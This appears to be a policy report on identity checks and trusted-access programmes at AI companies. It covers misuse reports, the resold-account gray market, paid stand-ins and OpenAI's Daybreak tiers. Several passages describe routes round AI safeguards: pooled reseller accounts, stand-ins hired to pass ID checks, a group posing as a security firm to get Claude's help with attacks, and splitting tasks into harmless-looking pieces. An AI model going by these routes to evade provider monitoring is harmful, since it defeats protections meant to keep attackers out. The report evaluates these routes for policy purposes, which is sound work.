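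Identity documents might be more useful against people who return after a ban. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* links an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. Anthropic found a Kenyan operation after OpenAI warned it about a repeat offender. If both companies had checked these people's identities and shared the results, the second company might have refused them at the start. Sharing results would require the companies to exchange personal data about suspected offenders, some of whom might be innocent.

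Anthropic reports that a North Korean hacking group opened four Claude accounts in October 2024. Anthropic's automated systems banned two of them before anyone had typed a prompt, and the group abandoned the other two. The systems recognised internet addresses and domains that other researchers had already linked to the group, so the bans didn't require an identity check.

This looks like deterrence from using Claude, although the group may have assumed that the other accounts would soon fail too. The group kept hacking, and outside researchers later counted more than 140 victims of the same campaign. Nobody can tell from this case whether there would have been more victims if the group had been able to use Claude.

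### Who is missing from the reports

Published cases are a poor sample of misuse. Anthropic says that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity. Suppose 900 people casually misuse a company's service under their own names, and 100 determined people misuse it under false or stolen ones. The company detects 5% of the casual misusers and 30% of the determined ones, who work for weeks and leave more evidence, so it finds 45 casual misusers and 30 determined ones. If it publishes one casual case and ten determined ones, 91% of the published cases involve false or stolen names, although 90% of misusers used their own.

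An identity check might deter many of those 900 people, even if each does little harm, but that effect would not appear in the published cases.

The reports also omit people who are too careful for the company to catch. The Iranian operators talked about their employers, and the Bangladeshi operator kept returning with the same software. A more disciplined offender with a convincing stand-in might never appear in a report, so the table may exaggerate how easily companies can identify misusers without documents.

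The bias would become worse after a company introduced a check, because people who gave up when asked for a passport would leave no case to investigate, while those who got around the check could still appear in reports. A report in which every offender had used a stand-in could therefore mean either that the check had failed or that it had stopped everyone else.

Counts of banned accounts don't show whether identity checks deter misuse. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Those accounts were chosen for research, and their number doesn't show how many people were behind them or how much misuse went undetected. One operator can have dozens of accounts, and Alibaba's alleged copying of Claude involved more than 3,500, according to ThePrint. If bans fell after a company introduced identity checks, the cause could be less misuse,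 fewer duplicate accounts or weaker monitoring.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Someone who can't or won't pass an identity check may turn to an open-weight model. Its maker cannot read the requests, ban the user or take the model back, and skilled users can remove much of its safety training. Large models need expensive hardware, but users can rent it.

In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed models. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the lag averaged about three months. That estimate relies on benchmark scores, and an open-weight model that scores well may still do worse than a closed one on long, unfamiliar tasks.

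The gap matters little for most of the influence operations in the table. Their operators wanted fluent articles and comments in several languages, which open-weight models can already write. OpenAI observed that the Russian and Iranian campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before the AI era, though AI made some of the work easier. The North Korean workers mostly needed help with ordinary programming and English, so a model from last year would probably be good enough.

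A stronger model may be more useful for breaking into computer systems because it can work longer without help and recover from its mistakes. But Anthropic reports that the hackers in its 2026 cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. These hackers did serious harm without the most capable models. If open-weight models are only months behind, they may already match the versions these hackers used, or may soon.

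There is less direct evidence that offenders have switched to open-weight models. OpenAI reported that a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware also asked it about further automation through DeepSeek. The group may have meant DeepSeek's online service rather than its downloadable model, and asking about a model doesn't prove that anyone used it. But AI companies can see only what happens on their own services, so their reports would contain little evidence of open-weight misuse even if it were common.

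Offenders' efforts to reach Claude suggest that open-weight models are not a perfect substitute. The activist could have downloaded a free model but stole keys instead, and the Iranian propagandists obtained foreign phone numbers. They may have valued Claude's ability, or the convenience of not needing their own hardware. A stolen key also makes somebody else pay for the computing. If convenience was the main reason, a check that made Claude much less convenient could push many of these users to open-weight models.

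### When only the strongest models are dangerous

Supporters of identity checks can reply that the checks don't need to stop every kind of misuse. If only the newest closed models can help with a particular attack, someone whom the checks keep out has no equally good substitute until open-weight models catch up. The harm prevented over T months is then roughly:

harm prevented = h × [e × L + f × (T − L)]

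Here h is the harm per month without a check, and L is the number of months before an open-weight model can do the same job. The check prevents a share e of the harm during those months and a smaller share f afterwards.

Suppose an identity check prevents 50% of the harm until a substitute for the AI system is available, and 10% afterward. Over two years, the check would prevent 15% of the harm if a substitute took three months to appear, 20% if it took six months, and 30% if it took twelve. For propaganda that open-weight models can already write, a substitute already exists, so the check would prevent only 10%.

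The formula may understate the value of the early months, because defenders can use them to fix weaknesses before the same ability becomes freely available. But it also assumes that the check works against the people who would do the most harm. If those people are mainly state hackers and thieves with stolen keys, e could be close to zero even for the strongest model.

Some evidence suggests that tight control of a new model can keep determined people out. The Russian-speaking group that attacked about 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to get a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and failed. However, a model open to a few organisations is much easier to protect than one open to anyone with a passport. Anthropic also credits its safeguards with greatly reducing what Fable and Mythos can do for a hacker, so the absence of known cyber misuse on those models doesn't show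 that identity checks would have the same result.

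## Claude's identity checks and the market in resold accounts

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026. It had already barred people in China and Russia from using Claude, and the ban had led to a trade in resold accounts. That trade continued after the checks began. Sellers' prices roughly show what it costs to get around an identity check at an AI company, although most buyers seem to want a good coding assistant and have no plans to harm anyone.

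### Who has to show a document

Anthropic explained the checks on a help page dated 13 April 2026. The wording had hardly changed by 21 June, according to Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, an anonymous comparison of the two versions. Users may face a check when they try to use "certain capabilities", during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. Anthropic doesn't name the capabilities or describe the behaviour that leads to a check. It says the checks are meant to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and meet legal obligations.

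Anthropic accepts original passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, but refuses photocopies, student cards and digital IDs. That rules out mobile driving licences, which can prove a single fact, such as the holder's age, without revealing the rest. Persona Identities, a company that verifies people for many businesses, runs the checks. In April Anthropic said they take under five minutes, so for an honest user with a passport to hand, the loss of privacy is a bigger burden than the time.

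The checks drew wider attention on 22 June, when TechCrunch reported on them. According to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks*, TechCrunch linked the checks to pressure on AI companies to reduce fraud and children's use of AI. A revised privacy policy that provides for ID checks took effect on 8 July.

Anthropic says it checks only a small subset of users, those it has flagged but not banned, so its check differs from one that everyone must pass at sign-up. Someone who is asked for a passport after making a suspicious request may well conclude that the company noticed the request. The check could then work like the warnings on the decoy website, which reached people while they were deciding whether to go on. But Anthropic also describes some checks as routine, so users can't be sure why they have to show a document.

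Anthropic doesn't appear to have published figures on how the checks affect misuse. It hasn't said how many people it asked for ID, how many gave up when asked, or how many of those who passed went on to break the rules. The company could learn a good deal by asking a random half of flagged users for ID and only monitoring the rest, though that comparison still wouldn't count misuse that people took to another service.

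### Retention, faces and legal requests

One privacy objection concerns how long the documents are kept. In the earlier version of its help page, Anthropic said that Persona must delete the data in line with limits set by Anthropic and the law, but didn't give the limits. In the later version, Anthropic dropped that sentence and said that it decides how long to keep the data, referring readers to the privacy policy for details. A user who reads only the help page can't tell whether a passport scan will be kept for a week or several years.

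Another objection is that a person can replace a stolen passport but not a face, and a selfie stored with an identity document is useful to anyone who wants to impersonate its owner. Anthropic answers that Persona holds the images and encrypts data in transit and at rest, and that Anthropic doesn't copy them or use them to train its models. To get the images, thieves would therefore have to break into Persona or take over the access that Anthropic keeps for reviewing appeals. But the thefts from IDScan and from Discord's contractor show that specialist firms can lose documents too.

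Anthropic also promises to use the data only to confirm who someone is. But the earlier version let Persona use it to improve its fraud prevention, and the later one lets unnamed "fraud prevention partners" use it to support fraud prevention. These uses go beyond confirming one person's identity, though they may be harmless, since a company that checks documents has to learn what forgeries look like.

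The objection about law enforcement is harder to answer. Anthropic says it will disclose verification data only when valid legal processes require it. The possibility of disclosure is also supposed to deter crime, because a misuser who is sure the police can never get their name has only a ban to fear. But a government could try to use the same legal processes to identify a dissident or a journalist's source. How well these people are protected depends on which governments' demands Anthropic treats as valid and how hard it resists the others, and the help page doesn't cover either.

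### Copying campaigns before the checks

Two months before the ID checks began, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude, which means training a weaker model on the output of a stronger one. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or nearly 700 per account. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

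The copying was deliberate and broke Anthropic's rules, but it may not be misuse in the same sense as extortion, since AI companies routinely distil their own models. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so they could help hackers or people trying to make biological weapons. That harm is indirect, and Anthropic also has a commercial reason to object. Even so, the copying shows what a well-funded group will do to get accounts.

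The companies reached Claude through resellers, who run large networks of accounts and sell access to them. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

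Anthropic says it identified all three companies with high confidence, without needing identity documents, by comparing internet addresses, the timing of requests, payment methods and other technical data. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and data from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. The chance of linking a detected act to a person or company (*a* in the formula for the expected cost of misuse) was therefore already high. But the sanction was weak because banned accounts were easy to replace.

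Identity documents could have made replacement accounts harder to get. In its February announcement, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people had exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. It gave no results from these changes.

### Buying access by the request

In China, a customer can use Claude without an account. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, written in May 2026, a month after the ID checks began, describes businesses known as transfer stations. They pass customers' requests to Anthropic through a pool of accounts abroad and send back the answers. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) found such resellers still advertising openly in November and taking payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

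The size of the trade is uncertain. One occupant of a Beijing office building said six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other models, according to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. The building is in a district full of universities and technology companies, so it may be far from typical. A report in the South Korean newspaper The Chosun put the number of resellers nationwide in the tens of thousands, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), but the basis for that estimate is unclear.

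Pooled access costs far less than official access. Qian reports that usage officially priced at a dollar usually sells for one yuan, about 14% of the official rate, and that some sellers offer it at 10% or even 5%. *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), an October column for ZDNet Korea, also reported American models on sale at 10% of the list price.

Resellers can sell so far below the official rate because they pay much less than that themselves. They divide one flat-rate subscription among several customers, or resell free credit and educational discounts. Some also buy accounts opened with stolen credit cards, though Qian could not establish how many. Chinese developers say some resellers also sell records of customers' conversations as training data, but nobody has verified how common this is.

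German researchers audited 17 resellers and found that many substituted other models for the ones customers had paid for. Access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical benchmark, compared with almost 84% for the official service. Someone who turns to a reseller to plan an attack may therefore get worse help than Anthropic's own service would have given. As in the earlier displacement example, misuse that moves to a less harmful tool is a partial success for the checks.

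### What the provider can see

Pooling also hides the customer from Anthropic. Suppose a reseller runs 500 accounts for 5,000 customers, and one customer asks for help with malware. Anthropic sees a request from the reseller's server, on an account that may be in the name of someone who has never used Claude. It can ban the account, but the customer's next request goes through another one. Unless the reseller cooperates, Anthropic has almost no chance of linking the request to the customer, however carefully it checked the account holder's passport.

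The reseller has the customer's payment details and can record the whole conversation, and WeChat and Alipay verify their users' identities. So Chinese police could probably find the customer if they wanted to, but Anthropic and the American police would struggle. A careful criminal might also hesitate to give a stranger a full record of a planned crime. According to Qian, some Chinese developers already warn that leaked conversations could lead to fraud or blackmail.

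Qian argues that resellers undermine Anthropic's monitoring because the company can no longer connect behaviour to a particular person. This seems right for a single dangerous conversation among thousands of ordinary ones, but it is less convincing for misuse in bulk. Anthropic caught the three copying campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent very similar requests, a pattern it could see without knowing who was behind them. Pooling mainly defeats protections that depend on knowing the user, so safeguards that examine the content of a request still work, since Claude can refuse to help with malware whoever is asking.

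### Paid stand-ins in Indonesia and Russia

Other sellers offer a whole account that has already passed an identity check. Antipov (2026) reports in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* that HK01, a Hong Kong news site, found advertisements for Claude accounts in the names of Indonesians. Prices ranged from 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $350) depending on the subscription, and the sellers did not guarantee that Anthropic wouldn't ban the account later.

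In a post that went viral in November, a user of the Chinese social network RedNote claimed to have ridden a motorcycle 1,500 kilometres from Bali to Sumatra, offering villagers cash to pass identity checks for accounts that would then be sold. The Indonesian outlet Tirto.id covered the post, but Antipov found no independent confirmation that any such deal succeeded. Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Promo Saham Gratis dan Jasa KYC Claude* (2026), an Indonesian blog post about similar claims on X, notes that neither Anthropic nor the police had confirmed them.

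The story about the motorcycle may be an invention or an advertisement, and HK01's price list is better evidence that a market exists. Still, the story is plausible. The same blog post makes another unconfirmed claim, that people signed up poor villagers for a share-trading app, sold the free shares each new user received, and gave the villagers rice. A firmer precedent is the black market around Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to prove that they are human. According to Qian, sellers offered scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30. Banks have long had the same problem with money mules.

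In Russia, intermediaries charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles to have someone else pass the check, according to Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026). They reportedly recruit citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan who work on building sites or in other businesses, and pay them a small fee. Demand appeared after Russian users began to face mass checks in October. The report relies on Baza, a Telegram news channel, so it is also weak evidence, but its lowest price is similar to HK01's, and both reports say the buyer may still lose the account.

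The stand-ins lose some of their privacy. A labourer who sells a face scan and a copy of a passport may never use Claude, but Qian warns that others could reuse the images to open fraudulent bank accounts or make deepfakes, and that the labourer would face the legal consequences.

Persona rejected more than 27 million selfies as suspected fraud in the first half of 2026, across companies in many industries. In September it introduced a way to re-examine suspicious checks after they finish. Antipov notes that outsiders don't know whether Anthropic uses this feature or how often it catches stand-ins. The number of rejections doesn't show how well the checks work, because one fraudster may try many times and the count leaves out the people who succeed.

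### What the prices show

| What the buyer gets | When reported | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled access, China | May 2026 | 5% to 14% of the official rate | Qian |
| American models, China | October 2026 | 10% of the official rate | 안 |
| Account in an Indonesian's name | November 2026 | About $50 to $350 | Antipov, citing HK01 |
| A stand-in to pass the check, Russia | November 2026 | About $45 to $60 | Life.ru, citing Baza |

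The price of pooled access does not appear to have risen in the six months after the checks began. If the checks had made accounts scarce, resellers would probably have had to charge more. This is only weak evidence that accounts did not become scarce, because the two reports may not cover the same models, and a reseller with higher costs could substitute a cheaper model instead of raising the price. The checks also reach only some accounts, which means many pools may have lost very few.

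The other two prices suggest that the check is a real obstacle for some people, since nobody would pay $50 to get past a check that was easy to pass. They also suggest that the check can add at most about $50 to the cost of an account. In the earlier invented example, a stand-in's account at that price would be worth buying even under fair monitoring, and just about worth it under weak monitoring.

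A price of $50 matters more to some misusers than to others. It is more than two months of a basic $20 subscription, so someone who only wants to try out a scam will probably not bother. The British ransomware seller, who charged at least $400 a copy, could buy eight accounts with the proceeds of one sale. The expense would be trivial for the extortionist who demanded at least $75,000 from each victim. The Bangladeshi operator with 29 accounts would need $1,450 to buy that many from stand-ins, which is a lot for one person producing fake headlines in a village.

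The price of a resold account matters more when Anthropic keeps banning accounts. At $50 an account, a misuser who has to replace one every month pays $50 a month, and one who has to replace it every week pays about $217 a month. A new account used to require little more than an email address and a phone number, so replacing a banned one cost almost nothing. An identity check makes each replacement more expensive, but the expense adds up only if Anthropic detects the misuse quickly.

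If all 24,000 accounts in the copying campaigns had needed a stand-in at $50 each, the stand-ins would have cost $1.2 million, or about 7.5 cents per exchange. A large AI company could afford that. Finding 24,000 people willing to take the checks for pay would be harder, and the price would probably rise as recruiters ran out of people who were easy to persuade. But if Anthropic had checked only one account in a hundred, the stand-ins would have cost $12,000.

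None of this applies to someone willing to use pooled access, which costs less than buying from Anthropic. They have to find a reseller, usually pay through a Chinese payment service, and accept that the model may be fake. These are real obstacles for an impulsive American teenager, but not for a determined criminal or anyone who already lives in China.

### Most buyers want to get round a regional ban

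Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, for what it calls national security reasons. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), both location and ownership again affect access under an updated policy that took effect on 12 November 2026, and Anthropic can check a user's identity after an attempt to connect from an unsupported place. The company therefore uses identity checks partly to enforce a rule about where people are, which is separate from their intent.

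Most of the customers described in accounts of the Chinese market are professors, students, engineers and hobbyists. IANS reports that they prefer Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Qian is herself an example, and feels lucky that she can still reach Claude from mainland China through a connection in Singapore without triggering a check. She notes that Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026. Some of that use presumably comes from people in China.

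People who buy resold accounts break Anthropic's rules on purpose, but an engineer getting help with a spreadsheet is not the kind of misuse this report is about. We therefore can't use resold accounts to estimate how many people with harmful plans get past the checks, although the accounts do show that it is possible to get past them. Qian argues that a terrorist who wanted help with a biological weapon could use the same route as a blocked programmer. Her reasoning is sound, though she gives no example of anyone doing this, and a terrorist would still face Claude's other safeguards.

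The regional ban may make it easier for criminals to hide. Thousands of ordinary programmers can support an industry of resellers, account suppliers and recruiters that a handful of criminals could not support alone. A criminal who joins them gets low prices and a large crowd to hide in, and if Anthropic spots pooled accounts, nearly all the people using them will be harmless. A provider that let everyone sign up honestly would probably face a smaller market in stand-ins, but it would give up whatever the ban achieves in keeping Claude away from the Chinese military and from companies that want to copy it.

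Anthropic could also try to stop the resellers. Feldman argues that the US government has the tools to go after them, and there are presumably far fewer sellers to pursue than buyers. But many resellers are in China, where the government isn't particularly eager to stop its own developers from using American models. Selling AI services without registration is illegal there, but Qian says most small transfer stations go unpunished. She expects a banned operator to be back in business within hours, because different people supply the accounts, run the servers and find the customers.

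Some resellers also set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud business, according to IANS. The document checks for organisations that Anthropic introduced after June might expose some of these companies, but others could pass with a genuine registration number and a director's genuine passport.

Enforcement also costs Anthropic money. Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) gives an upper estimate of $2.3 billion for the company's income from buyers of unauthorised access, though accounts that run on free credit or stolen cards bring in little or nothing. Even a tenth of that sum would give Anthropic some of the mixed incentives Meta had with scam advertisers. Unlike Meta, Anthropic has chosen to turn away a whole country's customers.

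### Russian and Chinese passports

The strongest complaints come from people who passed the check with their own documents. The Russian subscriber in New Zealand, where Claude is available, had a four-year visa and used Claude for development work. The user said the account was suspended immediately after the passport check and two days after a subscription payment. Russian citizens in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences, according to Tech Times UK's summary of a report by the news site Meduza.

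Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason, and its published rules don't list Russian citizenship as a ground for suspension. One user shared a message, supposedly from Anthropic, saying that the account was suspended because of a "large number of signals" that it had broken the usage policy, and that staff had reviewed those signals. Nobody has independently verified the message. If it is genuine, a Russian passport could have been one signal among several, alongside a VPN or a payment card from an unsupported country.

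EconoTimes reports that some Chinese passport holders say they lost their accounts after verification, while others could still use Claude. This suggests that Anthropic doesn't automatically ban Chinese passports, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic bans Russian ones. People who pass a check rarely post about it, so complaints on Reddit and Telegram can't show what share of Russian or Chinese users Anthropic turns away.

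Whatever the cause, users will act on what they believe. A Russian programmer in Armenia who hears that he may lose his account if he verifies with his own passport has a reason to pay $50 to use an Uzbek builder's. If he does, he will remain a customer, but Anthropic will not know his name and will instead hold the documents of a man who has never used its product. The company could weaken the incentive to do this by stating clearly whether nationality counts against people who live in supported countries.

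## Verified access to AI models for security and biology work

Anthropic checks ordinary Claude accounts to protect a service that most people can use. Trusted-access schemes instead use identity checks to give verified users fewer restrictions on sensitive work, while everyone else keeps the normal service and its refusals. OpenAI's scheme for cybersecurity is the best documented.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the problem with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might send it to fix a product before release, but a criminal might also send it after copying the code of a company they plan to attack. Both need the same answer, so a model that sees only the request must either fail the programmer or help the criminal. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading models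 were refusing a high share of requests from many defenders.

An identity check gives the provider information from outside the conversation. A job at a security firm and a contract to test a particular system are at least some evidence of the user's intent, which a passport doesn't reveal.

Whether verified access reduces misuse depends on what the company would have done without it. Suppose 100 attackers would use a powerful hacking model if it were public, and five of them could pass the check. The check keeps out 95 attackers if the company would otherwise have released the model to everyone, but it lets in five if the company would otherwise have released it to nobody. OpenAI argues for accepting that risk because attackers will soon have similar tools anyway, so defenders should get them first.

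### From organisation checks to Daybreak

OpenAI introduced its first identity check, Verified Organization, in April 2025. One identity document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI now has a stricter limit of one account or organisation per person, and it may block people who attempt several verifications. Neither the original limit nor the current one establishes that a user is a security professional.

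Trusted Access for Cyber followed in February 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. The scheme offered identity checks for individuals and an invitation-only programme for researchers who needed more permissive models. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced more tiers and a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could analyse a compiled program for flaws without its source code. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced that model's successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

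In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The scheme's newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, was released on 5 November. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to find exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first.

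The table shows the arrangements that OpenAI described at the end of November 2026.

| Access | Who can apply | Models that refuse less |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | The Blue models, plus GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber |
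| Red with separate approval | Selected Red organisations | GPT-6 Cyber |

In April OpenAI said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It doesn't appear to have published a membership count since then, or the share of applicants it rejects.

### What membership unlocks

OpenAI restricts security work in two ways. Separate software screens requests before the model completes them, and the model is trained to refuse some of them. Daybreak Blue removes most of the screening but keeps the model's refusals. The specialised models in Daybreak Red have been trained further to refuse less.

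OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many of a set of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into a working attack, each model completed. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

So on these requests, a criminal who lied their way into Blue would raise the compliance rate by half a percentage point, while one who got into Red would raise it by more than 93 points. OpenAI chose the requests, and the test measures how often a model complied, not how useful its answers were. We can also learn little from it about the everyday defensive work that Blue is meant for. But the results suggest that the check on individuals controls access to much less than the check on organisations does.

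When OpenAI introduced the two tiers, it said both were open to approved individuals. It has since closed Red to individual applicants, although a few people may have access as exceptions.

Some activities remain forbidden at every level. In February OpenAI listed stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. Members may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or share it with outsiders. OpenAI's software may still block an approved member's request or send it to another model.

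These rules partly depend on members' honesty, because a model can't easily verify whether a system's owner has agreed to a test. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asks for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused with or without Blue. An intruder could use such a tool to take over staff accounts, and a professional tester might need it to show a client how that could happen.

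On its Daybreak application form, OpenAI says that identification and information about intended use work together with its existing safeguards, and concedes that some misuse may continue.

### Anthropic's closed release

Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In spring 2026 it judged the model too dangerous for public release and shared it only with selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. For its publicly available models, Anthropic introduced a Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply for fewer restrictions on work such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system).

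A short list of partners makes checking easier because Anthropic can choose organisations it already knows instead of vetting thousands of strangers. But it also excludes almost everyone whose job is to defend computer systems.

At least a few unauthorised parties got access to Mythos despite its restrictions, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai daybreak security ai*. The Russian-speaking group that tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model failed, so the barrier did stop some determined people. But each partner has employees and contractors, so a company that vets 50 organisations may be relying on thousands of people.

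OpenAI doesn't let ordinary members pass their access to customers, but its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a partner programme that now lets approved companies build its cyber models into security products and services. The programme makes the models available to businesses that couldn't run them alone, but OpenAI must rely on its partners to know who the final customers are, much as a cloud provider relies on a reseller.

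### Biology and synthetic DNA

Biology raises the same difficulty, because a detailed question about how a virus spreads could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants to start an epidemic. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a Life Science Research Special Access Program, which offers a less restricted model for work such as biodefence to vetted institutions with an acceptable use and adequate biosafety and security controls. Anthropic's safety policy also allows the company to relax safeguards for trusted users. Neither company appears to have published figures on how such access affects misuse.

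For biology work, checking a user's institution can reveal more than checking their passport. A laboratory that handles dangerous viruses usually has a safety committee and locked rooms, and colleagues may notice if somebody starts an unexplained project. Punishing the culprit after an attack does much less good in biology than in most cybersecurity cases, because the attack could start an epidemic. Verification therefore has to work mainly by keeping dangerous people out.

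Makers of synthetic DNA offer a precedent. Since 2010 the US government has advised them to screen orders and customers. The companies compare each ordered sequence with the genes of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If they find a match, they ask for more information about the customer's identity, workplace and reason for needing the DNA. A university virologist with a plausible project can then receive a sequence that the company would refuse to send to an unknown person at a home address.

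Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested these safeguards with the FBI's approval. They used simple methods to disguise orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had sent them. In most cases the extra questions about the customer could not help, because the company had not recognised the order as dangerous.

Membership in a trusted-access scheme for AI matters to an attacker only if the standard model reliably refuses to help. A Chinese state-sponsored group that belonged to no such scheme persuaded Claude to take part in attacks by posing as a security firm. Careful vetting of members makes little difference if attackers can get what they need from the standard model by giving a plausible cover story or splitting a task into pieces that look harmless.

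A DNA company can also compare an order with a list of known pathogens, but an AI provider has no comparable list of dangerous requests about software. The same software flaw can matter a great deal or not at all, depending on who finds it and whose computer has it.

### Reputation and records

Despite these problems, the conditions for deterrence are better in verified access programs than on an ordinary chatbot. The provider has far fewer people to examine, as with large cloud customers, so it can vet them thoroughly and watch their accounts more closely.

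Members also have more to lose. A casual misuser who loses a $20 subscription can switch to another service, but a security consultant caught attacking a company may lose their job and future clients. This is a form of connectedness, because employers and clients can learn of misuse on one account. An employer that manages the account may learn of it before the police do.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. In the earlier example with fair monitoring, an identity check gave a misuser an expected penalty of $900. Suppose that closer monitoring raises the chance of detection to 30%, that the provider can link 95% of detected misuse to a person, and that half of those people face a sanction. If the sanction would be as bad for a professional as losing $200,000, the expected penalty becomes:

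0.30 × 0.95 × 0.50 × $200,000 = $28,500

This penalty is more than 30 times as high as before. Most of the increase comes from monitoring and the member's career, and only a small part comes from the identity check. A criminal with no legitimate career would face a much smaller penalty even if they passed the same check.

The monitoring requires records, which creates a problem for honest members. A penetration tester's conversations may describe a client's unrepaired flaws, and anyone who stole them could use those flaws to attack the client. Some customers therefore want zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their requests, but Daybreak approval doesn't include it. In April OpenAI warned that it might limit uses it couldn't see, and it now requires organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention to set up a separate system called Private Safety Processing.

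### Stolen keys and dishonest members

A verified account is worth stealing because it can do more than an ordinary one. If using a stolen account cut the chance of tracing misuse to the right person from 95% to 5%, the expected penalty in the last example would fall from $28,500 to $1,500.

OpenAI addresses this risk for individual members by requiring hardware security keys. New members had to use one from 1 September 2026, and existing members had until 1 October to comply. The key is a small device that stores a secret that can't be copied, and OpenAI checks the key's model when a member registers it. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. Members who lose their key can use a recovery key, but they must wait 48 hours to regain access.

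Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* argues that this requirement disrupts criminals who resell compromised accounts. Yubico has an interest in the policy because it sells such keys, including a set made for OpenAI users, but its argument is sound for stolen passwords. A thief in another country can't log in with a password alone, and someone selling an account has to post the buyer a device or stay involved in each login. Malicious software on a member's computer might still misuse an account after the member has logged in.

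Organisations follow different rules, and their programs can reach the models with API keys. Thieves have used stolen keys against other AI customers. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from internet addresses the organisation has put on an approved list, so a thief who copies a key would also have to send requests through the organisation's network.

None of these measures stops a dishonest member. In December 2025 two American security professionals pleaded guilty over their part in ransomware attacks. One had managed a team that helped companies respond to intrusions, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs on victims' behalf. Both could probably have passed a professional background check. One victim paid more than $1 million. With that much money available, even an expected penalty of $28,500 might not deter someone like them.

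No public report appears to describe a verified member of Daybreak using the scheme to attack someone. That is mildly encouraging, but it would be easy to read too much into it. Let p be the share of members who abuse their access, and q the chance that a case of abuse becomes public. Then, for n members:

chance of no public case = (1 − pq)ⁿ

Suppose a scheme has 3,000 members, one in 1,000 is an abuser, and one case in ten becomes public. We would expect three abusers, but there would be a 74% chance of hearing about none of them. So we can't tell from the public record whether a scheme has had no abuse or a few serious cases.

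Mistakes by the provider can also weaken a check. OpenAI disclosed that it had found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Blue access from the people affected, who had to apply again. It didn't say how many there were or whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed.

### Who counts as a defender?

In April OpenAI wrote that it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria, such as strong identity verification. This is reasonable, because a company that sells AI has no special authority to decide who is a legitimate security researcher.

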